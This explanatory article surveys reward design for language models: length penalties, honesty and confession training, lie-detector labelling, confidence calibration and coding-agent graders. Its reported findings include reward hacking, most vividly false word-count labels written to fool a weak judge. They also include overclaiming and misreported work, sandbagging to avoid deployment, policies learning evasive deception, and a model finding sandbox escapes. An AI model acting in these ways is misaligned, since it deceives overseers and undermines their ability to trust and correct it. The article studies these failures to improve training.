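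The proposed method, GDPO, standardizes each reward within the group, adds the results, and then standardizes the sums across the whole training batch. The response that earns both rewards now gets +1.41 before that last step. GDPO wouldn't fix the problem with a small γ, because standardizing a length penalty on its own removes γ entirely. A developer would have to control the penalty through a separate weight.

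Liu and colleagues trained three models on about 40,000 competition-level math problems, using a yes-or-no length reward that gives 1 to any response of up to 4,000 tokens. With both GRPO and GDPO, the smallest model reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness dropped. Correctness then recovered more with GDPO than with GRPO, where it began falling again after about step 400. The table shows accuracy on AIME, the hardest of their five benchmarks, with the share of responses over 4,000 tokens in parentheses.

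| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO reduced accuracy less than GRPO did, but all three models still scored lower on AIME than before training. On the other four benchmarks, accuracy sometimes rose and never fell by more than 0.7 points with either method. Displacement therefore appeared mainly where problems needed long solutions. These comparisons are with the models before training, so the length reward may also have held back gains that training on correctness alone would have produced.

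Reducing the weight on length did little to protect accuracy. For DeepSeek-R1-7B, cutting the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many responses exceeded the limit, and only a cut to 0.25 clearly increased that number. Liu and colleagues explain that the policy optimizes the easier reward first unless the weights differ enough to offset the difference in difficulty.

A gate that let only correct answers earn the length reward worked better. With it, GDPO raised the 7B model's AIME accuracy to 57.7%, above its starting point, although 12.3% of responses now exceeded the limit. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) also compared the two approaches, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Rewarding brevity only in correct answers produced higher accuracy and shorter responses than rewarding it in all answers.

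In a coding experiment, Liu and colleagues then added a third reward, given to programs that run without an error. With GDPO, the share of programs that failed to run fell on all four benchmarks, including from 13.2% to 2.5% on CodeContests. But the share of tests passed also fell on all four, by between 0.2 and 3.3 points.

### Comparing correct answers with one another

Peng and colleagues' basic formula already has a gate, since wrong answers earn nothing for being short. They identify two further faults in it.

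One problem concerns the average that each response has to beat. Suppose a group has two correct answers, of 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, and two wrong ones, and γ is 0.1 per thousand tokens. The rewards are 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25. The longer correct answer is below average, so training discourages it, as a speed reward can discourage slow but correct programs. This happens because wrong answers add zero length to the average. The formula in effect compares the 8,000-token answer with a typical length of 2,500 tokens, although the correct answers average 5,000.

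The other fault is that γ is the same for every problem. A value that allows long solutions to hard problems may be too lenient on easy ones, while a stricter value discourages the reasoning that hard problems need.

Their replacement, called Dynamic Decoupled Conditional Advantage (DDCA), calculates the accuracy and length advantages separately.

1. It compares each answer's correctness with the average correctness of the others.
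2. It compares the length of each correct answer only with the lengths of other correct answers, and converts the result to a score between 0 and 1, where longer answers score higher.
3. It multiplies the length advantage by the share of answers that are correct, so that the penalty weakens on hard problems.
4. It subtracts the result, times a strength β, from the accuracy advantage.

In the example, with β at 0.3, the two correct answers get advantages of 0.74 and 0.60. Training reinforces both, but still reinforces the shorter one more.

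Peng and colleagues trained on 2,470 competition problems and tested on four benchmarks. GSM8K contains school problems, and AIME25 is the hardest of the four. The table shows accuracy and average tokens for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

| Training | GSM8K | AIME25 | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2%, 1,683 | 21.9%, 12,158 | 65.0%, 6,612 |
| Correctness only | 85.1%, 1,921 | 25.0%, 11,202 | 68.1%, 6,061 |
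| GRPO with basic penalty | 76.1%, 421 | 23.3%, 10,160 | 64.6%, 4,747 |
| DDCA | 85.0%, 1,211 | 26.5%, 9,616 | 68.5%, 4,908 |

Unlike the GDPO results, this experiment includes a run trained only on correctness. Relative to that run, DDCA cut the average length by 19% without losing accuracy. The basic penalty cut length slightly more but lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.

Most of that loss came from the easiest problems. The basic penalty lowered the score by 9 points on GSM8K and only 1.7 on AIME25, although a fixed γ is supposed to be too lenient on easy problems. Standardization is a likely explanation, because easy problems often produce groups in which every answer is correct, and the penalty reaches full strength in those groups. A second model showed the same pattern, losing 10 points on GSM8K and 3.3 on AIME25.

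Scaling the penalty by difficulty also seems to matter. Without that step, DDCA's accuracy on AIME25 was 21.9%, no better than before training. But AIME25 has only 30 problems, so differences of a point or two are uncertain. On the second model, DDCA also scored a point below the run trained only on correctness.

### When the thinking phase disappears

The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes many other ways to adapt a penalty to a problem. Some methods set a token budget according to difficulty, and others adjust the penalty as accuracy changes. Ling and colleagues use the length of the response itself as a sign of difficulty. In the version they analyze, a correct answer earns

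reward = 1 + α / √length

and a wrong one earns 0. With α = 4, shortening a correct answer from 400 tokens to 100 raises its reward from 1.2 to 1.4. Shortening one from 10,000 tokens to 6,400 raises it only from 1.04 to 1.05. Even a very long correct answer earns more than 1, so it always stays well ahead of a wrong one.

Researchers trained versions of DeepSeek-R1 that normally write out their thinking in a marked section before answering. To their surprise, this section disappeared from most answers to easy problems after training. It remained in 26 of 1,319 answers on GSM8K, 162 of 500 on the harder MATH500, and all 30 on AIME. In a published example, the answer without the section still includes a line of working.

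Ling and colleagues regard this as the model learning which questions need thought. The accuracy results mostly support this interpretation at moderate settings. With α at 4, the 7-billion-parameter model used 87% fewer tokens on GSM8K and lost 2.5 points of accuracy, while its AIME accuracy rose by one point. Larger values of α were more harmful.

| α, 7B model | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
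| Before training | 92.6% | 92.4% | 54.7% |
| 4 | 90.1% | 91.3% | 55.7% |
| 8 | 91.9% | 88.5% | 50.7% |
| 10 | 87.6% | 78.9% | 42.3% |

All the training problems came from GSM8K. At α = 8, accuracy had dropped by almost nothing on similar problems but by about four points on both harder benchmarks, so a developer who tested only on similar problems would have missed the larger drop. The policy had learned to write less in general, including on problems that needed longer answers.

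The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar decline in a recommendation model that generates queries. A fixed length penalty first led the model to produce queries directly, with little visible reasoning. As the penalty continued, the reasoning disappeared faster than the model learned to ground its queries in the input. The report notes that a short response can mean either that the user's intent was obvious or that the model guessed a popular query. Setting an exact target length doesn't help, because the model can reach it by repeating itself.

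### What shorter reasoning leaves out

*InfoDensity* (2026) argues that rewarding only length and correctness leaves the intermediate steps unsupervised, so a model can learn to write reasoning that looks concise but is incomplete. *ConPress* (2026), which shortens reasoning without a length penalty, counted words that typically signal different kinds of reasoning, such as "first" for planning and "check" for verification. In the shortened reasoning, words signaling exploration and verification became much less frequent relative to length, while those signaling planning hardly changed. Much of the removed text came after the model had reached a solution. But verification is also how a model catches its mistakes, so the loss may matter more on unfamiliar problems.

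Shortening a model's reasoning can also cause losses outside mathematics. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models with shortened reasoning on qualities that efficiency studies usually ignore. One method they tested, L1, uses reinforcement learning to control how long a model reasons. Another fine-tunes the model on pairs of answers in which the better one is also shorter. The table shows how often each model refused harmful requests, how often it recognized that a text didn't contain the answer to a question, and its accuracy on a multilingual test.

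| Model | Refuses harmful requests | Recognizes unanswerable questions | Multilingual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.8% | 75.8% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3-8B with L1 | 58.8% | 79.0% | 68.2% |
| Qwen3-8B with answer pairs | 65.0% | 75.0% | 65.6% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 21.5% | 51.0% | 26.2% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B with L1 | 20.3% | 34.6% | 25.7% |

L1 made the larger model less likely to refuse harmful requests but improved its other two scores. It barely changed how often the smaller model refused, but made that model much more likely to answer questions that had no answer. A developer couldn't have predicted from one model what the other would get worse at.

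The researchers suggest that shorter reasoning leaves less room to consider harm, or that the additional training overwrites earlier safety training. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it has no model that received the same training without the length objective. The milder results from answer pairs are also hard to interpret, because that method shortened reasoning less than L1 did on the safety test and lengthened it by 4.5% and 6.7% on two sets of AIME problems.

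### A penalty that made reasoning longer

Length penalties can also counteract a judge's bias toward long answers. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), Zeng, Huang and colleagues at Tencent trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, science and open-ended requests together, using a learned reward model to score the open-ended answers. Without a length penalty, those answers quickly grew longer, while the thinking before them stayed about the same length.

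The researchers added a penalty based on how much longer the answer is than the thinking. This penalty is zero until the answer exceeds the thinking by 512 tokens, then increases steadily to a maximum of 1 at 2,048 tokens. A second penalty applies to any answer longer than 1,024 tokens. With both penalties, thinking and answers grew together, and answers were shorter on average than without the penalties.

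The policy stopped padding its answers and began reasoning at greater length, which looks like restoration, but the first penalty also encourages padded thinking. A policy that writes a 3,000-token answer after 500 tokens of thinking receives the full penalty, and it can avoid that penalty by adding 2,000 tokens of thinking, whether or not they help. A token count accurately measures how brief an answer is, but not how much useful thinking came before it.

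The comparison with and without the penalties covers only length, so it doesn't show that the additional thinking was useful. The complete method did well on outside tests. Its 8B model scored 86.2 on Arena-Hard, compared with 79.6 for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version with thinking turned off, but the two models differed in many ways besides the penalties.

### Length penalties for coding agents

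A coding agent's work includes tool calls and their results as well as text, so developers have to decide what to count. For Composer 2, Cursor combines the tokens used for thinking, tool calls, tool output and the final message with the numbers of tool calls and turns. Counting all of these makes it harder for the policy to save on one by spending more on another. If *x* is the weighted total, the penalty is

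*C*(*x*) = ((1 + *kx*)^(1−*q*) − 1) / (*k*(1 − *q*))

The settings *k* and *q* control how the penalty curves. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, chosen here for illustration, the penalty simplifies to 2(√(1 + *x*) − 1), and its slope is 1/√(1 + *x*).

| Total work *x* | Penalty | Marginal cost of more work |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 24 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 99 | 18 | 0.1 |

The penalty always grows with the amount of work, but each addition raises it by less than the one before. Cursor chose this shape because users notice every extra step on a task that needs only a few tool calls, whereas a long task may involve hundreds. A linear penalty with a slope of 0.5 would reach 49.5 at *x* = 99, which could train the policy not to attempt long tasks properly. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* credits the length penalty with producing efficient habits, such as making several tool calls at once.

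Cognition had a similar experience with its coding model SWE-1.6. An earlier preview overthought simple problems, made tool calls one at a time and sometimes repeated the same reasoning in a loop. *Introducing SWE 1.6* (Choudhury, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding a length penalty reduced the overthinking and looping and encouraged parallel tool calls. With the penalty, the number of turns stopped growing, and the share of tasks solved was similar to that in training without it. This is good evidence that much of the extra work was unnecessary for solving the tasks, though code quality, for example, could have fallen without changing the solve rate.

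Cognition's bug detector, SWE-check, reads a programmer's latest changes and reports likely bugs, and it has to finish before the programmer loses patience. Feng, Ling and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing SWE-Check* that when the reward combined accuracy and speed from the start, the model could meet the time target with extremely fast but superficial checks that missed real bugs.

Training in two phases worked better. The first phase, which was much longer, rewarded only how well the model found bugs. The second added a penalty for estimated running time, based on how long people waited before switching away from an early version. For example, if 30% of them had left by 20 seconds, a 20-second run would be penalized by roughly 0.3.

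The order probably matters because a policy learns from the responses it already produces. If a model isn't yet good at finding bugs, a careful search adds little reward but is always penalized for the time it takes, so training favors quick searches. After the first phase, careful searches add more reward than the penalty removes, and the policy can learn to do them faster. The dip in correctness in Liu and colleagues' runs fits this explanation, since the policy there also optimized the easier length reward first.

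The two-phase method delayed the tradeoff but didn't remove it. Early in the second phase, SWE-check became faster with almost no loss in performance. As training continued, it kept getting faster but became noticeably worse at finding bugs. The developers chose when to stop training based on how people used the product.

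## Experiments with rewards for honesty

Honesty is harder to grade than length because it depends on whether a statement matches what the model did or had reason to believe, and a judge usually sees only the statement. If the commit message for the booking patch says "tested on leap years", a judge that reads only the message can't tell whether the model ran that test, so it may reward a false claim.

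### What an honesty judge can see

Developers rarely have access to a model's beliefs in a form they can interpret. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that developers who base rewards only on behavior therefore cannot directly reward a model for saying what it believes, but they can reward it for true statements. In the paper's example, a football referee earns a reward for every call that a perfect video review upholds. The referee does best by calling what they believe happened, even though some calls will be wrong. Honesty may still be the best strategy if the reviewer makes random mistakes, but not if the reviewer has a consistent bias.

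Graders of AI agents may well be biased toward confidence. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), which measured how often agents oversell incomplete work, suggests that a grader may rate a report that admits partial coverage below one that claims the job is finished. An agent that claims to have finished an easy task has usually done so, but on a long and tedious task, making the claim takes far less effort than doing the work. The paper did not test whether such grading causes overclaiming, but it notes that OpenAI attributes false claims that its o3 model made about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

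*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) recommends checking each claim in a report against the record of what the agent did, and scoring the report separately from the task. It also warns against penalizing only false claims, because an agent can avoid those by leaving things out. Agents may learn to evade even a detector that checks every claim. The paper leaves open whether such feedback would improve reports without slowing the work.

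### How confessions work

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes scoring the report separately, a method the company tested on a version of GPT-5 Thinking.

1. The model answers a prompt, and the usual graders score the answer on correctness, style, helpfulness, safety and other qualities.
2. A system message requests a report on that answer, called a confession. The model lists every instruction and constraint, stated or implied, that the answer should have met, assesses whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties.
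3. An LLM judge scores the confession on whether the list is complete and the assessment accurate.
4. Training applies that score only to the confession. Admitting a fault never lowers the answer's reward.

The judge can grade a confession without being told in advance whether the answer complied, so developers can request confessions in ordinary training tasks as well as in special honesty tests. But without that information, the judge has the usual problem of determining whether the confession is accurate.

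OpenAI tested the trained model on 12 evaluations that were designed to provoke misbehavior and differed from its training tasks. In one, the task was to write a program that would run in essentially zero seconds, which is impossible. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the model confessed to its misbehavior at least half the time in 11 of the 12 evaluations.

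Averaged over the evaluations, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all responses. This figure depends on how often the model misbehaves as well as how often it confesses. A model that misbehaves in 44% of responses and confesses in 90% of those cases would score 4.4%, and so would a model that misbehaves in 8.8% of responses and confesses in half of those cases.

The results of the five hallucination tests are more informative.

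| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The four shares add up to 95.3%, so they are approximate. Going by these shares, the model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations, but it also falsely confessed in about a fifth of the answers that had none. A false confession does less harm than a hidden fault, though someone still has to investigate it.

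### One weak judge for two tasks

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI deliberately used a poor judge. The tasks set a word count for every sentence. One prompt asked for a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, in sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge, a weaker OpenAI model that counted badly, scored both the answers and the confessions.

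The policy learned to label its sentences with the required counts, writing "(12)" or "(18)" after each one regardless of its real length. The weak judge's scores rose, while a stronger evaluator found that the answers were getting worse. Policies got the same kind of false credit from judges with planted biases.

The confessions improved over the same training run, and by the end the policy confessed to nearly 100% of the answers that broke the word limits. In the chef example, it reported that the letter did not meet the required counts, though it had labeled the sentences as if the letter met them.

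A policy could reach 100% on that measure by confessing every time. But confessions were also highly accurate when the answer did comply, and more accurate than the judge's verdicts on the answers. The judge probably did better with confessions because they showed where to look. It could check an admission by confirming one wrong count, instead of counting the words in every sentence as it had to when grading the letter.

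### When admitting a fault pays

Barak and colleagues explain the result by arguing that honesty in confessions is the path of least resistance. Suppose that on a hard programming task, an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and an attempt to trick the grader has a 50% chance of succeeding. Training then favors the trick. Even if the confession judge is just as easy to fool and believes a false denial 50% of the time, an honest admission earns more if the judge accepts it more than 50% of the time. That should be easy, because the model can point to the line of code where it cheated.

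The confession judge can therefore be quite inaccurate, as long as it accepts true admissions more often than false denials. It may not do so when a fault is subtle. If it accepts 95% of false denials but only 90% of true admissions, confessing earns less reward on average than denying. Barak and colleagues expect blatant and deliberate misbehavior to be the easiest to prove, so the incentive to confess should be weakest for subtle faults.

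The argument also assumes that the model recognizes what it did wrong. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed a mistake. Rewarding honesty can't bring out information the model doesn't have. If a model wrongly concludes that its date code handles leap years, its honest confession will repeat the error.

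The fixed format leaves another gap. Barak and colleagues note that a model might answer every question in the report truthfully and still not reveal a problem nobody thought to ask about. A confession about the booking patch would mention the copied module only if the model listed avoiding duplicate code among the implied objectives. A model's written reasoning can reveal such problems without anyone asking about them. In preliminary tests by Barak and colleagues, monitors often did worse with confessions than with the written reasoning, although many of these tests concerned the influence of hints and biases rather than wrongdoing.

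On one evaluation, confessions appeared to get worse with training. The evaluation tested for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, by telling the model that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. After confession training, fewer confessions identified the sandbagging as a failure to meet an objective. The researchers read the cases and found that most were borderline, because the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the threshold. Such a confession is better than a denial, but it leaves out the motive, which a safety team would most want to know.

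### Honesty or thoroughness

Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after training and found that they changed most when the model had misbehaved. In those cases, confessions from the trained model were much more likely to identify the misbehavior as the reason an objective failed, while those from the original model had often expressed uncertainty. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well.

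Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic whose group has studied similar methods, doubts that these gains come from greater honesty. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without the training. The evaluations gave the model reasons to misbehave in its answers, but no clear reason to lie about those answers afterward. Marks's best guess is that the training made the confessions more thorough.

Marks bases part of this view on other experiments, in which honesty training worked only where the model would otherwise have lied. *Spilling the Beans* (Li et al., 2026) trained models to admit factual mistakes, then questioned them about hidden objectives. This detected the objectives almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1, while the baseline model lied and scored 0. One part of the training taught models to give wrong answers half the time, and the other taught them to admit those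 answers were wrong. Marks reports, from correspondence with an author, that the second part had almost no effect without the first.

Marks's group got a broader improvement by training a model on honest answers to questions it would have lied about. Average honesty rose from 27% to 52% across five tests, three of which used models the researchers had trained to lie. The group also tried reserving a separate part of the output for honesty, as confessions are meant to do, but this did no better than making the model more honest in general.

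Barak and Wu accepted much of the criticism. Wu examined the untrained model's failures and found no deliberate omissions in them either, so the evaluations contained little or no lying for the training to correct. They were more confident that the model hadn't simply learned the training judge's preferences, because a different judge graded the evaluations and looked for a specific behavior in each one. But Wu acknowledged that the training judge tended to favor longer confessions and that false confessions became slightly more common on some evaluations. Both would be expected if the model had only become more willing to admit things.

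The two sides disagree most about the weak-judge experiment. Wu argued that it shows confession training working on dishonesty that arose naturally, since the policy came up with the false word counts by itself. Marks replied that confessions might have improved without the training. In unpublished experiments with a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks, Marks had seen no sign that the model became worse at admitting the cheating. Barak expects that accuracy would have stayed flat without confession training. A run with the same task reward and no reward for confessions would settle the question, but OpenAI had not done that run.

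The cause of the improvement may not matter much to a developer who wants better reports from current models. It matters more for a future model that has something to hide, because a model that has only learned to be thorough may still lie when it has a reason to.

### Better reports on the same work

Confession training at least partly restores a model's reporting of bad behavior, but OpenAI states that confessions do not prevent the behavior. In the weak-judge experiment, the letters got worse while the reports about them became nearly perfect. A user who saw only the letter would have been misled by its false counts.

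*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* warns that confessions could lose their value if a developer uses them to penalize bad answers. Suppose that an accepted confession earns 1 point, and that the judge accepts 90% of true admissions and 50% of false denials. Admitting a fault then earns 0.4 points more on average than denying it. But if the developer also subtracts 1 point from the answer's reward for every admitted fault, denying it earns more on average. The penalty therefore encourages the model to hide its faults as well as to avoid them.

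Training a model to confess could also change its answers indirectly, because the same parameters produce both. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in a separate set of added weights. Developers switch these weights off while the model does its ordinary work, so training the reporter can't change the answers.

### How much an honest answer has to earn

The argument for confessions depends on how the reward for an honest report compares with the reward for a bluff. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) varied the relative size of these rewards in *Honesty Is a Race*. In one task, a model reads a Python function and answers that it is either correct or buggy. If it answers "buggy", it must include an input on which the function fails, which a program can confirm. No set of tests can prove that a function is correct, so the model receives a reward of *b* for answering "correct",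 without any check, and *r* for a confirmed failing input.

On a buggy function, bluffing by answering "correct" always earns *b*. The honest answer earns *r* only if the model finds a working input, which happens with probability *p*, so it earns *pr* on average. The model should therefore stay honest when *pr*/*b* is greater than 1. If *p* is 0.7 and *b* is 1, a reward of *r* = 1 is too low because the ratio is 0.7, while *r* = 2 raises it to 1.4.

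The researchers tested this on small models with the Python task, a logic task, and school math problems where "I don't know" received the guaranteed reward. Honesty did not collapse in any run with a ratio above 1. Just below 1, it sometimes persisted because the reward also trained the model to find better evidence, which raised *p*. To confirm this, they ran a control that rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, honesty collapsed in all nine controls. In the runs with a real check, it persisted in five, and two more were undecided.

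Paying too much for the honest answer also caused harm. The table shows how often two models recognized correct programs as correct.

| Model | Before training | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 80% | 79% | 45% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 74% | 78% | 52% |

At a ratio of 3, the models caught around 90% of the buggy programs but also called about half of the correct ones buggy. Each figure comes from a single run. Training had made the models more likely to answer "buggy" on both faulty and correct code. If confessions behave the same way, large rewards for admitting faults could lead models to confess to many that don't exist.

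Bottman and Oblomkov also examined whether the bluffing models could still tell the cases apart. Before training on the logic task, they fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. In the models where honesty collapsed, the probe still ranked the two kinds of case correctly 92% to 99% of the time, so the activations still contained the information that the models had stopped reporting.

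The researchers suggest starting with a large reward and reducing it once the model has improved. On a harder version of the logic task, training that began at a ratio of 0.92 left the model between 20% and 47% honest. A model that trained first on a reward for valid evidence alone, and then at the same ratio, ended up 78% to 82% honest.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

One kind of honesty is stating confidence that matches how often one is right, and a developer can check this without seeing inside the model. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied rewards for both correct answers and accurate confidence. One family of rewards uses the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy. If *c* is the stated confidence, the reward is 1 − *k*(1 − *c*)² for a correct answer and −*kc*² for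 a wrong one, where *k* sets the weight on confidence.

A model with probability *p* of being right earns the most by stating a confidence of *c* = *p*, and its average reward is then *p* − *kp*(1 − *p*). At *k* = 1 this equals *p*², so an honest attempt earns more than 0 on average even when the chance of being right is small. At *k* = 2 the average reward is negative whenever *p* is below 50%. The model can then earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0 and is perfectly calibrated. For example, if the model has a 30% chance of being right, an honest attempt earns an average of 0.09 at *k* = 1 and −0.12 at *k* = 2.

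Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B with these rewards. The table shows accuracy on two sets of math problems and on HotpotQA reading questions from which they had removed some sources.

| Reward | HotpotQA easy | HotpotQA hard | DeepMath easy | BigMath hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 32.3% |
| *k* = 1 | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 31.2% |
| *k* = 2 | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
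| Confidence only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With *k* = 2, the model lost more than half of its accuracy on the hard reading questions and a smaller share on the easy ones, as the formula predicts. On DeepMath it stopped giving any correct answers, and late in training it sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. This is displacement, because the model gave accurate confidence scores for useless answers. Accuracy on BigMath hardly changed, so a developer who tested only on BigMath would have missed the problem.

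With *k* = 1, accuracy stayed within about two points of training on correctness alone in these columns. On BigMath, the model's confidence also matched its accuracy well, whereas training on correctness alone left it overconfident. But meeting the paper's conditions doesn't guarantee a good result. A hybrid of the Brier score and a logarithmic score also met them, yet it lowered accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems to 33.1%.

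### Training on labels from a lie detector

Most questions about a model's conduct have no answer key. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) instead used a detector that reads the model's internal activations, like the probe in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments. They built a dataset of 65,000 prompts, each with a truthful response and one that contradicts information in the prompt. In one example, a finance chief asks about rumored problems with an app, and the deceptive response denies an incident recorded in the app's log.

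The researchers trained the detector on 5% of the data and used it to help label the rest. They simulated cheap labelers, who prefer a lie they don't notice to the truth, and expensive labelers, who examine any response the detector flags. A lie the detector missed was worth 2, the truth 1, and a lie it caught −1. The researchers then trained the policy either with GRPO, using a reward model trained on the labels, or with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the labeled pairs directly and doesn't sample new responses.

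GRPO and DPO both produced mostly honest policies in some settings. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, 8% of the GRPO policy's responses were deceptive. When the detector caught fewer than about 75% of lies, that rate rose above 85%. With DPO, the rate of deceptive responses stayed below 25% at realistic detector accuracy.

The jump happened even though the average lie in the data was worth much less than the truth. With a detector that catches 70% of lies, the average lie was worth 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1. But GRPO reinforced the lies that escaped, so the detector missed far more of the trained policy's lies.

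Three factors decided whether a policy became honest:

- **Detector accuracy:** the share of lies that the detector caught when labeling the data.
- **Exploration:** how much the policy tried new responses during training, which GRPO does and DPO does not.
- **Regularization:** the strength of the penalty for drifting from a reference model. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought GRPO's deception rate close to zero.

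Cundy and Gleave recommend limited exploration, a strong penalty and a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, along with a separate monitor that isn't used in training. Their setup was harsher than confession training in one respect, because an undetected lie always earned more reward than the truth. They used simulated labelers and didn't measure whether the responses were useful.

A follow-up paper, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), tested the method on larger models. With the amount of drift held constant and detectors that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of responses for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. Better detection explains only part of the drop. The larger models were also less deceptive before reinforcement learning began, and the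 limit on drift kept them close to that starting point.

The detectors worked less well on unfamiliar text. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a detector on responses from other models and applied it to responses from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it flagged more than half of the truthful ones at its most sensitive settings. A cheaper version of the method counts every flagged response as a lie instead of having a labeler review it. Deception rates stayed about the same even with many false alarms, but the researchers didn't test how penalizing so many truthful responses affected the models' other abilities.

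## What companies report from training coding agents

Most of the experiments so far used models with at most 32 billion parameters and tested them on benchmark tasks. Cursor's Composer 2 has about a trillion parameters, Cognition built its model SWE-2 on one with 2.8 trillion, and programmers use both at work. The two companies can therefore see problems that appear only at that scale or only with real users. But they sell the models they describe, and they choose what to publish. They also rarely report a run that leaves out a single grader, so readers can seldom tell which grader caused even a clear improvement. Their accounts of failures are more convincing than their claims of success, because a company gains little by inventing a failure.

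### Three graders against "AI slop"

In *Introducing SWE-1.5* (October 2025), Teo, Jha and colleagues blamed training on tests alone for "AI slop", meaning code that is too verbose and uses too many try-catch blocks. These blocks intercept errors so that a program can continue. A reward based on tests may well encourage them, because intercepting an unexpected error can keep a test from failing and the reward doesn't penalize the extra lines.

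Cognition responded by building training tasks with three kinds of grader. Tests check correctness, rubrics cover code quality and the approach taken, and an LLM agent uses a browser to check that a product's features work end to end. Many tasks use all three. For the booking bug, tests could check the date calculation, a rubric could penalize the copied module, and the browser agent could try to book a room for 29 February.

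To find loopholes, Cognition used a process it calls reward hardening, in which human experts try to get past the graders without doing the work. Teo and colleagues report that several rounds uncovered many gaps in the tests and significantly reduced false positives, though they give no figures and say the process needs more research. They don't mention gaps in the rubrics, where a loophole is harder to define.

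Cognition published no measurement of code quality for SWE-1.5. As evidence for the model, it cited speed, a score on SWE-Bench Pro (which grades patches by running tests), and daily use by many of its engineers. It described the training as small in scale and expected stronger effects on quality in later models.

### How Cognition rewarded SWE-2

Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives the reward for a later model as

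*R* = *S* − λ*C*

*S* is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, *C* is the attempt's cost, and λ is the weight on that cost. The model has several effort levels, each with its own λ, and Cognition trained all of them in one run. Cognition based each λ on how much the untrained model's success rate rose when it spent more at that level. For example, if another dollar raised the success rate by five percentage points, λ would be about 0.05 per dollar.

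With this formula, code quality can affect the reward only as a condition of success, so the policy has no incentive to improve it beyond the minimum required. The formula also penalizes failed attempts for the resources they use, so on a task the policy can't solve, giving up sooner earns a higher reward.

Users had complained that the previous model, SWE-1.7, explored too much and overthought simple tasks. At its medium setting, SWE-2 made its first edit after a median of 18 steps, compared with 48 for SWE-1.7, and it scored higher while taking 58% fewer turns. The cost penalty may not explain all of this improvement, because SWE-2 also started from a base model almost three times as large. Cognition attributes the more focused exploration to the model's higher intelligence.

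To harden its graders, Cognition also began using earlier checkpoints of SWE-2 to find weaknesses. A checkpoint is likely to try the same tricks as the policy in training, including ones human experts may not think of. People can also miss weaknesses in the sandbox (the sealed environment where the model works). Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) reports that staff attacked the sandbox extensively before training, but the model still found new vulnerabilities four times in a test that had it try to escape.

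### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

In June 2026 Cognition released a benchmark for the quality that SWE-1.5's rubrics were meant to reward. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. The projects' maintainers wrote the tasks and the grading criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task, and defined what would make a patch good enough to merge.

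Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would reject any patch that fails them. The rest cover qualities such as style and readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets. In the booking example, a maintainer would probably make copying the date module a blocker, while the short fix would lose only a few points for its missing commit message.

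An LLM judge grades readability and conventions, but programs check much of the rest:

- A patch's own tests must fail when run on the original, faulty code. A test that passes there doesn't detect the bug.
- Limits on the files and the number of lines changed catch patches that do more than the task needs.
- The project's own build and style checks must pass.

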